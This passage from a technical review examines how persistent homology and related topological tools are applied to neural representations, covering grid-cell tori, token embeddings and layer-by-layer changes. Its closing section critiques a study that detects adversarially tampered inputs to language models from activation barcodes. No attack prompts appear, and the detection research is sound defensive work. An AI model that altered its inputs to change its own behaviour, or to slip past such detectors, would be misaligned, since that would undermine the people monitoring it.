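- *The choice of concept.* There are only seven weekdays, so a concept with real intermediate values, such as colour, may behave differently.

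A barcode could show whether the arcs are empty, but not whether the model uses them. Even if prompts filled the whole ring, later layers might ignore small differences in angle. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using that circle for the calculation. Only interventions on the activations can test whether the model uses the arcs.

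### Shapes with the same Betti numbers

The weekday ring shows that a loop can be real without being continuous. Surfaces pose a further difficulty, because a torus has the same Betti numbers (1, 2, 1) as a sphere with two circles attached. The sphere encloses the void, and each circle adds a loop.

*Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* lists conditions under which homology determines a surface. The surface must be two-dimensional around every point, have no boundary or singular points, and be orientable, which excludes surfaces such as the Klein bottle. The sphere with two circles fails these conditions because its circles are one-dimensional and the points where they join the sphere are singular. With real data, researchers rarely know whether the conditions hold.

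*Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou, 2025) separates the two shapes with the cup product, an operation in cohomology. Cohomology has the same Betti numbers as homology, but it represents a loop by a cut across it instead of a path around it. A cut assigns 1 to every edge that crosses it and 0 to every other edge. On a torus, one cut blocks travel around the hole and another blocks travel around the tube.

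The cup product of two cuts a and b assigns the number a(xy) × b(yz) to each triangle with corners x, y and z, taken in a fixed order. The number is 1 only if edge xy crosses a and edge yz crosses b. On a torus the two cuts meet at one point. Two triangles fill the small square around that point, and one gets 1 × 1 = 1 while the other gets 0 × 0 = 0. Every other triangle gets 0, so the total is 1. An odd total over a closed surface means the product is not trivial. On the sphere with two circles, each cut lies on its own circle, so no triangle touches both and the product is 0.

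The cup-length of a shape is the largest number of features of dimension 1 or higher whose product is nontrivial. It is 2 for the torus and 1 for the sphere with two circles. Persistent cup-length computes these products at every scale and gives the range over which the cup-length is 2. When Ivshina and colleagues sampled both shapes, only the torus had a range with cup-length 2.

A closed, orientable surface with two loops whose cup product is not trivial must be a torus or several tori joined together. For such a surface, the Betti numbers 1, 2, 1 already imply a torus. Computing cup-length is more useful when nobody knows whether the data form a surface, because a cup-length of 2 still rules out a sphere with two circles attached. The software for this computation uses coefficients 0 and 1, which also give a Klein bottle a cup-length of 2. Ruling out the Klein bottle requires checking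 that each loop's cup product with itself is trivial.

Cup-length also avoids some mistakes that result from counting long bars. A common rule, used in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, sorts the loops by persistence and accepts a torus if persistence drops most after the second loop. A torus with an extra circle attached has three long loops and can fail this rule, but its cup-length is still 2. When Ivshina and colleagues attached a sphere to a torus, the longest H2 bar came from the sphere, and the cup product correctly linked the two loops to the second-longest bar.

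Noise can make the method fail. On a torus with radii of 5 and 2, it succeeded in every trial with noise of up to 0.2 per coordinate. With noise of 0.3, it succeeded in 80% of trials that used 250 landmark points and in none that used 150.

### The torus in grid cells

The best-known torus in a neural representation comes from rats. Grid cells are neurons that fire when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice covering its surroundings. Cells in the same module share a lattice spacing and orientation but are offset from one another. When the rat moves by one lattice step, the module returns to the same state. The module's possible states therefore correspond to one rhombus of floor with its opposite sides glued together, which is a torus. The torus is a property of the neural code, since the floor has no holes.

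Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded six modules in three rats. They counted each cell's spikes in bins of 10 milliseconds, smoothed the counts over 50 milliseconds, and dropped moments when the rat moved slower than 2.5 cm per second. Then they standardised each cell's rate, thinned out the time points and kept six principal components. (An ideal hexagonal pattern made of three waves needs six dimensions, a sine and a cosine for each wave.)

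In an open enclosure, all six modules had one long H0 bar, two long H1 bars and one long H2 bar. These bars lasted longer than any bar in 1,000 versions of the data with randomly rotated spike times. Rotating the spike times breaks the coordination between cells, so the comparison shows that the long bars depend on this coordination. It does not test whether the coordinated activity forms a torus or another shape with the same Betti numbers.

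The torus also appeared on a wheel-shaped track, where the hexagonal pattern was distorted. During sleep, it appeared in five of the six modules in REM and in four in slow-wave sleep. The module that lacked it in both had only 72 cells. The other module that lacked it in slow-wave sleep did show a torus when the analysis included only the cells that fire in bursts. Each cell also kept roughly the same place on the torus between the enclosure and the track, which is difficult to explain if the torus came only from the animal's surroundings.

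Ivshina and colleagues applied cup-length to 27 of these recordings, each covering one module on one day in one kind of behaviour. They call the recordings modules, but only six modules are distinct. They found cup-length 2 in 17 recordings, whereas the count of long bars had suggested a torus in 24. In two of the ten failures, the diagrams had the right number of long bars, but the void was born only after the longest loop had died, so no scale contained both. The other eight had noisy diagrams, possibly because of too few cells, a mix of cell types within modules, or subsampling to 500 landmark points. Failing to detect cup-length 2 is therefore weak evidence against a torus. Detecting it in the other 17 rules out the sphere with two circles, which the bar counts could not do.

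di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score between 0 and 1. They compared each barcode with an idealised copy in which only the two longest loops and the longest void keep their lengths, and rescaled the bottleneck distance between them. All six modules had passed the test of Gardner and colleagues, but two scored clearly lower than the rest and probably had more than two long loops.

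Di Sarra and colleagues shifted individual spikes in time. Shifts of about 100 milliseconds made little difference, but shifts of between 100 and 500 milliseconds, depending on the module, destroyed the torus and hardly changed the hexagonal firing maps. In simulations, cells with hexagonal firing fields produced barcodes much closer to the real ones when their firing also followed the brain's rhythms. A hexagonal map for each cell is therefore not enough to produce a clear torus in a finite recording. They also warn that smoothing, PCA and selecting the most active moments may affect the result.

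### Does the torus preserve distances?

A torus in the barcode does not show that equal distances on the floor correspond to equal distances between neural states. The mapping between them could stretch some parts of the floor and compress others without changing the Betti numbers. Gardner and colleagues noted that the mapping may not preserve distances, because walls, corners and rewards distort the grid pattern.

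Sansford and colleagues tested this with recordings of about 150 cells from a rat in a square enclosure 1.5 metres wide. Relying on their theorem about distances in high dimensions, they linked each neural state to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path through this network between each pair of states. They did the same for the rat's positions on the floor. If the mapping preserves distances up to a constant factor, one set of path lengths is a linear function of the other, apart from a small offset caused by noise.

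They compared three ways of measuring distance between positions:

| Distance between two positions | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Straight line across the enclosure | The neural states copy the floor |
| Straight line after moving both positions into one rhombus of the lattice | Positions one lattice step apart are the same |
| The same, but paths can leave the rhombus on one side and re-enter on the opposite side | The neural states form a torus |

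The third distance gave the best linear fit, which is evidence that the torus preserves local distances. The data deviated from a straight line at the longest distances, and Sansford and colleagues think errors in the estimated rhombus probably caused this. They compared correlation coefficients without a formal test, so mild stretching remains possible. The result also applies only to the open enclosure, whereas the grid pattern was most distorted on the track.

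Yao and Yoon (2025), in *Topological Decoding of Grid Cell Activity via Path Lifting to Covering Spaces*, show how much of the floor can be recovered from a torus without position data. They used cohomology to assign each neural state two angles, one for each loop of the torus. Whenever an angle jumped from just below a full turn to just above zero, they added a turn, which unrolled the path on the torus onto a plane. In simulations with one obstacle, short stretches of the unrolled path differed from the true path by an average of 1.2% of the environment's size.

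This match holds only after an affine transformation, which can stretch and shear the path as well as rotate and move it. Yao and Yoon use the true positions to find this transformation. The angles run from 0 to 360 degrees however long each loop is, so they give the layout of the path but not its distances. Sansford and colleagues needed the rat's recorded positions to compare distances.

### Are token embeddings a manifold?

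A manifold is a space that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension around every point, as a ring or a torus does. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) directly test whether token embeddings have this property. Token embeddings are the vectors that a language model looks up for each token in its vocabulary before any layer runs. Unlike activations, they do not depend on the surrounding text.

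The test picks one token and counts how many others lie within distance r of it. Doubling r doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. On a d-dimensional manifold the count grows like r^d, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes significantly at some radius, the test rejects the hypothesis that the tokens near the chosen token lie on a manifold.

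Robinson and colleagues also test a more permissive model, called a fibre bundle, in which the slope can fall as r grows. On a long rope, for example, the count grows like r³ while the ball is smaller than the rope's thickness, and like r once the ball is larger. An increase in slope contradicts this model too. This happens when a circle is joined to a sphere. The count in a ball centred on the circle near the join grows like r until the ball reaches the sphere, and then grows faster.

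| Model | Tokens tested | Tokens where a manifold is rejected | Tokens where a fibre bundle is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 at small radii, 7 at large |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 at small radii, 1 at large |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 at small radii, 2 at large |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | None |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but a manifold has to be regular everywhere, so one genuine failure is enough to rule one out. Passing the test is not evidence of a manifold. The tokens that fail are mostly word beginnings and fragments. Some of the tokens that contradict the fibre bundle hypothesis have several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "monitor".

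The test complements persistent homology because it measures local dimension, not holes. It could detect the singular points of the sphere with two circles, which the Betti numbers miss, but not the two loops of a torus. Persistent homology detects loops but does not require the points to lie on a manifold.

The theorem behind the test applies only at radii below the reach, which is small when a manifold bends sharply or nearly touches itself. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, so a rejection could mean either that the dimension changes or that the embeddings lie on a sharply curved manifold.

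Uneven density can probably have the same effect. In the example of seven tight clumps on a circle, a ball centred in one clump gains no points until its radius reaches 0.87. It then takes in the clumps on both sides and the count triples, so the slope jumps even though all the points lie on a circle.

Robinson and colleagues also argue that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable responses. They prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings carry over to the output of a typical transformer. They leave experiments on actual responses to future work.

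### Can sparse autoencoders capture a manifold?

Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring by grouping the features of a sparse autoencoder, so it matters how such features represent a curved shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways. In the compact way, a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains the whole shape. In tiling, each feature covers one part of the shape.

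Three feature directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct a ring centred on the origin of a plane. Feature strengths cannot be negative, but each pair of directions covers the third of the plane between them, so the three pairs cover all of it. An autoencoder could instead use seven features, one per day of the week. If only one is active at a time, the reconstructions lie on seven rays and cannot reach the arcs between days.

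Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many features each one needed to reconstruct a concept's shape. All five needed many more features than the shape has dimensions. They call this regime dilution, because many partly redundant features share the shape. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. For weekdays, different features responded to different days.

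Sparsity discourages an autoencoder from activating several features together, which could push its reconstruction of an activation between two days towards one of them. The reconstructions would then have long H0 bars that the original activations lack. A researcher testing for gaps should therefore compute the barcode from the activations themselves, or at least compare the two barcodes.

How features are grouped also matters. Engels and colleagues grouped features whose directions are similar, but features that cover different parts of a shape can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model to estimate how strongly each pair of features tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. For the leading features of colours, days and temperatures, these estimates clearly separated the three concepts, while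 similarity of direction did not. The method also found a group of features related to measurement uncertainty in scientific text, which the researchers had not looked for.

Bhalla and colleagues use "manifold" loosely for curved, low-dimensional structures, and say it is an open problem whether these meet the strict definition. Part of their evidence is that moving an activation from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average changes the output smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found that the smoothness depends on the layer, so a smooth response at one layer does not show that the model represents the points in between.

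Temperature and colour allow a better test of continuity than weekdays do, because a researcher can add prompts for intermediate values, such as temperatures between 20 and 21 degrees or colours between two named ones. If the model represents the concept continuously, the longest finite H0 bars should shrink as the researcher adds these prompts.

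## Whether topology changes with depth and training

A claim that activations form a ring concerns one layer of one trained network. Other studies compare layers, or checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training), and conclude that the shape of the data becomes simpler or more complex. Activations can grow, shrink and stretch a great deal between layers or checkpoints, so these conclusions depend heavily on how researchers measure distance and summarise the bars.

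### Nine disks that merge into one

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that neural networks work by simplifying topology. They built datasets with known Betti numbers. In the simplest, one class fills nine separate disks and the other fills the region around them, which is a single piece with nine holes. The others use linked rings and nested spherical shells. They trained networks with at most ten layers and 50 neurons per layer until they classified every training point correctly, and repeated this at least 30 times for each design.

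To compare layers, the researchers linked each point to its k nearest neighbours and defined the distance between two points as the number of links on the shortest path between them. This distance stays the same if the whole cloud grows or shrinks. For the nine disks, they carried k = 14 and a scale of 2.5 over from the input to every later layer, so two points connect when they are at most two links apart. They used persistent homology only to help choose these settings. In the later layers they counted features at that single scale, because computing full barcodes for thousands of networks would have taken too long.

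By the output, each class had nearly always become a single piece without holes. How quickly this happened depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step that follows each layer's weights. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, reduced the Betti numbers fastest. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.2, was slower. Tanh, a smooth function that maps every value to between −1 and 1, was slowest and occasionally increased the Betti numbers. In shallower networks, most of the reduction happened in the last few layers.

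Naitzat and colleagues attribute the difference between ReLU and tanh to invertibility. ReLU sends many inputs to the same output, so it can glue separate regions together. Tanh has a continuous inverse, so it cannot change topology in exact arithmetic. They suggest that tanh changes topology in practice through rounding errors.

This explanation does not fit leaky ReLU, which also has a continuous inverse. If all the hidden layers have 15 neurons, their weight matrices are almost always invertible, so neither tanh nor leaky ReLU can truly merge the nine disks until the final layer narrows to two neurons. Yet the measured number of pieces fell through the hidden layers with both functions. Rounding is unlikely to explain this, because in double precision tanh rounds to exactly 1 only for inputs above about 19, and leaky ReLU does not level off at all. The disks probably moved so close together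 that points in one disk became some of the 14 nearest neighbours of points in another. This change in geometry would appear in the neighbour graph as a change in topology.

*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* avoids this problem by working in the input space. A ReLU network divides the input space into polyhedra and applies a single affine map (a linear map plus a shift) on each. The network can change the topology only where it maps different inputs to the same output. The method finds such inputs by linear programming, glues them together and counts the remaining holes, without needing a distance between activations. Measured this way, the topology simplified much more gradually than Naitzat and colleagues had found. But the method requires a good estimate of the input's topology, and the polyhedra become impractical to compute when the input has many dimensions,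 so it does not extend to language models.

Shahidullah (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations*, found a similar split by depth in a small experiment on a torus with a twist like a Klein bottle's. The early layers roughly preserved the torus's topology, and the deeper layers changed it. Topological features seemed to last longer in a network with an invertible activation function, although noise made them hard to measure.

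### The same network at three scales

For real data, Naitzat and colleagues did not know the correct Betti numbers, so they could not choose a scale in advance. They projected images of handwritten digits onto 50 principal components, trained ten-layer networks to recognise one digit, and added up the Betti numbers of the activations for that digit at three scales. These are some of their totals for the digit 0:

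| Activation function | Scale | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
| Tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At a scale of 1.5, the tanh network simplifies the digit at almost every layer. At 2.5, the total falls from 6 to 1, climbs to 14 and falls again. At 3.5, the total stays the same until the output, where it rises. The ReLU network ends with a single piece at all three scales, which is better evidence of simplification, but its total rises from 2 back to 6 at 2.5.

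*Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (Shaw, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to networks that compute their activations through repeated exchanges between neighbouring layers instead of in one forward pass. In the nine-disk data, the disks merged on average 3.6 layers later than in ordinary networks of the same design, and they merged earlier in smaller networks than in larger ones.

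Two choices in this study make a decline easier to find. Shaw and colleagues time the simplification by the lowest Betti number reached so far, so they don't count the increase if pieces merge and later separate. On handwritten digits they tried scales from 0.1 to 0.9 and concentrated on 0.2 and 0.3, because the clouds stayed fragmented at smaller scales and quickly became connected at larger ones. These choices are reasonable for comparing when different designs simplify, but the results are weak evidence that simplification is universal.

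### Activation landscapes and rising complexity

In *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance* (2021), Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik trained 100 ReLU networks on almost the same nine-disk data and reached a different conclusion. They saved each network at several levels of training accuracy between 50% and 100%. At every layer they centred the activations of one class, divided them by the largest distance between any two points, and computed the barcode for loops. They then turned the barcode into a persistence landscape, the stack of tent-shaped functions described earlier, and used its overall size to measure topological complexity.

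Topological complexity did not fall steadily from layer to layer, and it changed less steadily as accuracy rose. It also tended to increase with training. In permutation tests, the persistence landscapes differed significantly between all the accuracy levels compared, but these tests do not show the direction of the change.

The two studies made different choices at almost every step:

| Choice | Naitzat and colleagues | Wheeler and colleagues |
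|---|---|---|
| Class tracked in the nine-disk data | The disks | The region around them |
| Features | Pieces | Loops |
| Distance | Links in a neighbour graph | Euclidean, divided by the largest distance |
| Scale | One, fixed at the input | All scales |
| Summary | Number of features | Size of the landscape |
| Networks | Fully trained | Several stages of training |

The summary alone could reverse the result. A bar of length p produces a tent of height p/2 and width p, and the area under the square of this tent is p³/12. The landscape's size is therefore

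complexity = √(sum of p³/12 over all bars)

Suppose a class has nine loops at one layer, each with a persistence of 0.1. At the next layer, eight have closed and the ninth has widened to a persistence of 0.3. The number of loops has fallen from nine to one, which suggests simplification, but the complexity computed from the persistence landscape has risen from 0.027 to 0.047.

Dividing by the largest distance also makes the measure sensitive to outliers. If one activation moves outwards until the largest distance doubles, all the other bars become half as long, although the rest of the cloud has not changed. The complexity then falls to about a third of what it was. Averaging over 100 networks reduces this effect only if such outliers are rare.

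These differences make the two results compatible, but we can't tell which choice is responsible for the discrepancy because Wheeler and colleagues did not also count loops at a fixed scale in their networks.

Their experiment on handwritten digits instead used local homology around the origin, which treats all points beyond a certain distance as a single point. In the trained networks, the activations for each digit stretched out along a line from the origin. Ten such lines with their far ends joined form nine independent loops, so the complexity rises as the digits separate. Here, rising complexity means that the classes are easier to tell apart, which Naitzat and colleagues inferred from falling Betti numbers.

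### Measuring the overlap between two classes

Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, measured how much two classes overlap, instead of the shape of one class. The method places a ball of radius r around each activation in both classes, then computes the Euler characteristic of the region where balls from one class overlap balls from the other. The Euler characteristic is the number of pieces minus the number of loops plus the number of voids. If the two classes meet in two separate patches, it is 2, and it drops to 1 when the patches merge. The overlap mass is the sum of its absolute value over a range of values of r.

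The Euler characteristic uses the same kind of growing complex as persistent homology but requires only the number of simplices of each dimension. On the same data, computing it took 3.7 seconds per pair of classes, against 31.7 seconds for an existing method that computes bars. However, features can cancel. A ring-shaped overlap has one piece and one loop, so its Euler characteristic is 0, the same as for no overlap. Majhi added a check for this case, and it never triggered in 52,650 measurements.

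The overlap mass has units of length, so Majhi also divides it by its average value after shuffling the class labels among the points. This ratio is about 1 when the two classes are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are well separated. These calculations all use activations projected onto a few principal components, usually five.

To test when classes separate, Majhi trained five copies of ResNet-20, a small image network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. He compared successive checkpoints from before training to epoch 80, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. He ran 12,375 tests, one for each combination of 45 class pairs, 11 steps between checkpoints, five places in the network and five copies. Two of the five places contain the same activations, so a fifth of the tests are repeats.

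Each test splits the images into eight groups and computes the change in overlap for each group. If training had no effect, each change would be as likely to be positive as negative. The p-value is therefore the share of the 256 possible sign combinations that give an average change at least as large as the observed one. The smallest possible value is 2/256, or 0.008. Majhi then corrected for testing 45 pairs at a time.

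### When the statistic measures size

With the raw overlap mass, 5,633 of the tests were significant, including all 1,125 tests of the first epoch. In those 1,125 tests, the classes appeared to overlap more after the epoch than before. This result was in the wrong direction, since the mass relative to shuffled labels fell over the same epoch.

The cause was the size of the activations. They spread out during the first epoch, and in the deepest part of the network the average mass with shuffled labels grew about twentyfold. Suppose this average rises from 1 to 20 while the classes separate enough to lower the ratio from 0.8 to 0.5. The raw mass then rises from 0.8 to 10. The tests correctly detected an increase in mass, but it came from the larger scale of the activations. Later in training, the raw mass also showed a cluster of significant changes in the first part of the network, where the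 ratio was flat and the activations were shrinking because of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

Majhi then divided the mass by the largest scale in the calculation, which is half the median distance between points. This reduced the number of significant changes to 2,707, of which 2,026 were decreases in overlap. About two thirds of the significant changes came in the first eight epochs. The deepest part of the network had 873 significant decreases and the first part had 42.

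Even these results depend on the correction for multiple tests. The usual correction assumes a certain kind of dependence between the tests, which Majhi did not prove. With a correction that does not need this assumption, only 254 changes remained significant, all in the first epoch. The evidence for early separation is therefore strong, but the smaller amount of separation that seemed to follow later cuts in the learning rate was no longer significant.

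Majhi repeated the tests on the same images with statistics that take less computation. The nearest-neighbour rate is the share of each activation's five nearest neighbours that belong to the other class. The mean-based statistics compare the class averages or the average distances between and within classes.

| Statistic | Significant changes | Towards separation | Towards overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
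| Overlap mass, scale-free | 2,707 | 2,026 | 681 |
| Nearest-neighbour rate | 3,456 | 2,933 | 523 |
| Mean-based statistics | 9,448 | 6,017 | 3,431 |

The nearest-neighbour rate showed the classes separating at the same point. The mean-based statistics rose or fell at almost every step, because any drift in the class averages changes them even if the overlap stays the same.

Topology added little in the other comparisons too. On handwritten digits, the overlap ratio for each pair of digits had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often a classifier confused them. The nearest-neighbour rate reached 0.86, and the error of a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the same points, reached 0.83. Across 96 image networks, the raw overlap mass predicted test accuracy well (R² = 0.94), but the ratio predicted it poorly (R² = 0.34) because it removes information about size. Standard measures that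 included linear probes reached 0.99, and adding the overlap features did not improve on this. Beyond these alternatives, the Euler characteristic mainly offers a way to measure the joint overlap of three or more classes, and overlap at different scales.

### Depth, random labels and weight decay

Majhi's results for depth are closer to those of Naitzat and colleagues than to those of Wheeler and colleagues, with exceptions. In a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, the average overlap ratio fell from 0.72 at the start to 0.63, 0.57 and finally 0.18. In a vision transformer trained from scratch, it fell to 0.31 at the sixth block and then rose to 0.39 at the end. The nearest-neighbour rate kept improving over the same blocks, so the two measures gave conflicting evidence on whether the classes were still separating. In a larger transformer pretrained on other images, the overlap ratio declined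 steadily apart from small fluctuations.

A network can also separate classes whose images have nothing in common but their label. Majhi gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and trained a ResNet-20 until it had memorised them. The overlap ratio stayed at about 1 in the earlier parts of the network and fell to 0.26 in the last part, where all 45 pairs of classes were significantly separated. So separation in the last layers shows only that the network has fitted its labels, which it can do without finding structure in the images.

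Removing the overall size of the point cloud does not always make overlap mass a reliable measure of class separation. Across matched pairs of networks, adding weight decay lowered the scale-free overlap mass in 1,743 of 2,160 tests in the deepest part of the network. But the mass with shuffled labels also fell, and the ratio of true-label to shuffled-label mass rose for 32 of the 45 pairs of classes. Weight decay had simplified the whole cloud without separating the classes any better than chance. Data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped and flipped images, did separate them, lowering the ratio for 44 of the 45 pairs.

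### The early burst in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on new data, raises the same problem of size. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* follows the activations of four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They trained on answers that people had preferred as helpful, answers preferred as harmless, or a mixture of both, and saved a checkpoint every five steps at the start.

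The researchers measured how fast the topology changes by the Wasserstein distance between the H1 diagrams of consecutive checkpoints, which they call topological velocity. This distance matches the points of two diagrams as the bottleneck distance does, but it combines the distances between all matched points instead of keeping only the largest.

In every model, the velocity rose, peaked and fell early in training. It peaked at step 15 or 20 in Gemma-3-1B and at step 5 or 10 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. To check whether the timing was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the order of the checkpoints and recomputed the share of movement that fell in the first third. This share was significantly larger in the real order than in the shuffled ones for 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data. Retraining three of the models with three random seeds gave almost the same curves.

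The early burst is therefore reproducible, but these checks do not show that the topology changed. A cloud that grew during the first 20 steps and then stopped would pass both. If a loop lasts from scale 25 to 26 and the whole cloud grows by 10%, the same loop then lasts from 27.5 to 28.6. In the persistence diagram, the distance from the old point to the new one is greater than the total distance from both points to the diagonal, so the Wasserstein distance treats the growth as one loop disappearing and another appearing.

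The researchers compared the topological velocity with three simple statistics: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between points. All three showed the same early burst. In Gemma-3-1B, the centre's movement and the total variance returned to baseline by about step 35, while the topological velocity stayed elevated. Phi-3-mini showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that persistent homology detects reorganisation that the simple statistics miss.

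The longer tail could also come from small movements of many short bars. Small, unrelated movements of individual activations largely cancel in an average, but the Wasserstein distance adds up how far every bar moves, and an activation cloud has many short bars. A structureless Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and dimensions had about 238 H1 bars, all of them accidental. If the bars in the activations are mostly of this kind, continued small weight updates would keep the velocity above zero without any loop of interest appearing or disappearing.

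Two further calculations could separate these explanations. The first would divide each checkpoint's activations by their median distance before computing the diagrams, to show how much of the burst comes from growth in the activations' scale. The second would replace the activations at each checkpoint with Gaussian points of the same covariance and move those points smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, to show how much velocity a cloud without loops produces. Zigzag persistence could then test whether particular loops survive between checkpoints, which the distance between two diagrams cannot show.

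The burst also does not depend on the kind of training data. The helpful, harmless and mixed runs, three of each, were indistinguishable during the early window (p-values of 0.92 to 0.998 in the three models tested). The researchers report differences at the end of training, mostly in the size of the change rather than its direction. This evidence is weaker because it compares the final checkpoints of single runs, which cannot separate the effect of the data from variation between runs.

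The change in the models' outputs followed a similar course. In four of nine runs, the topological velocity peaked at the same checkpoint as the change in the predicted next words. In the other five, it peaked one checkpoint earlier. A lead of one checkpoint is the smallest the experiment could detect, so it is weak evidence that the representation changes before the behaviour does.

### Removing the effect of scale

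A researcher comparing layers or checkpoints can remove the effect of overall size in several ways, and each has its own weakness.

| Method | What can still look like a change in topology |
|---|---|
| Divide by the largest distance | One outlier moving outwards, which shortens all the other bars |
| Divide by the median distance | A cloud that becomes simpler as a whole, as with weight decay |
| Count links in a neighbour graph | Separate groups moving close together relative to the spacing of their points |
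| Use the ratio of death to birth | Stretching in one direction, or noise that makes all distances more alike |
| Divide by the average of a null model at the same checkpoint | Any other difference between the data and the null model |

The last method is usually the safest for comparisons because the null model goes through the same changes in size, spread and density as the data. It also provides a quick check on results that use raw distances. If the null average moves in the same direction as the observed statistic, as it did in Majhi's first epoch, the result may reflect a change in size.

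Measures computed from weights instead of activations have a similar weakness. Neural persistence summarises the H0 bars of a filtration on each layer's weights, and some researchers use it to measure a network's complexity. Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, found that in the later layers of deep networks, neural persistence is roughly equivalent to the variance of the weights.

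## Telling kinds of input apart by their barcodes

If a classifier can tell two kinds of input apart by their barcodes, the barcodes must differ. The difference could come from loops and clusters, or only from the distances between activations, which simpler statistics measure directly.

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result of this kind for language models. It compares activations from normal inputs with activations from inputs altered to change the model's behaviour, in six models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters.

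### Perfect accuracy on sets of activations

Each point is the activation at the last token of one input. At each of five layers, the researchers drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 normal activations and 64 of 4,096 tampered ones, and computed H0 and H1 for each subsample. They reduced each subsample's barcode to 41 numbers, which they call a barcode summary. Thirty-five of these are the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles of five quantities: the deaths of H0 bars, and the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of H1 bars. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their entropy, computed separately for H0 and H1.

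Many of the 41 numbers are correlated, so the researchers dropped those that correlated strongly with one they had already kept. This left four to nine numbers per layer in Mistral 7B. The number of H0 bars was kept at all five layers, although it cannot help a classifier because it is the same for every subsample of 4,096 distinct points. It was probably kept because a constant does not correlate with anything.

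A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, learned from 70% of the 128 summaries at each layer and classified the remaining 30%. It made no mistakes at any layer of any model. For comparison, the researchers trained three linear classifiers on 1,000 normal and 1,000 tampered activations from Mistral 7B, one activation at a time:

| Layer | Linear discriminant analysis | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Barcode summaries |
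|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The barcodes beat all three linear methods only at layer 1, where the best of them made one error in 200. The linear methods did worse when an autoencoder first compressed the activations to 128 numbers, and their lowest score was 62%, at layer 8.

### Why sets are easier to classify than single inputs

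The barcode classifier labels a set of 4,096 activations that all come from the same condition, whereas the linear classifiers label one activation at a time. Labeling a large set is far easier because averaging over it removes most of the noise.

Suppose the edges of the minimum spanning tree are 2% longer on average for tampered inputs, and individual edge lengths vary by 20% around their average. A classifier that used the length of a single edge would be correct only 52% of the time. The average length of about 4,096 independent edges varies by only 0.3%, so a classifier that used this average would be correct more than 99.9% of the time.

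The linear classifiers would improve in the same way if they judged sets of activations. Even the one with 62% accuracy flags about 24 percentage points more of the tampered activations than of the normal ones. In a set of 4,096, chance typically moves the flagged share by less than one point, so counting flags would separate the sets perfectly. The table therefore doesn't show that barcodes contain more information than the activations' coordinates do.

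Fay and colleagues found further signs of averaging when they varied the subsample size. As the subsamples grew, summaries from the same condition varied less, and the gap between the conditions widened relative to that variation. In the middle and last layers, 30 subsamples of only 100 activations each were enough for perfect accuracy.

Because the classifier works on sets of inputs, it also cannot be used to check whether one particular input is suspect. A single input gives only one activation per layer, and the barcode of a single point is uninformative.

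### The same activations in training and test

The dataset has just over 62,000 inputs, normal and tampered together. Drawing 64 subsamples of 4,096 takes 262,144 activations per condition, so the subsamples must share activations. The 70/30 split divides the barcodes, not the inputs. If the two conditions are equally common, about 99.8% of the activations in a typical test subsample also appear in at least one training subsample. Even if one condition had all 62,000 inputs, the figure would be about 95%.

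This overlap probably did not create the difference between the conditions, since a classifier with nine or fewer numbers can't memorise thousands of activations. But because of the overlap, the perfect score shows only that two fixed pools of activations have different barcodes. Almost any two pools of text would differ a little. For example, the activations for news articles and programming questions could easily differ by 2% in average spacing, and the same procedure would then separate them without error.

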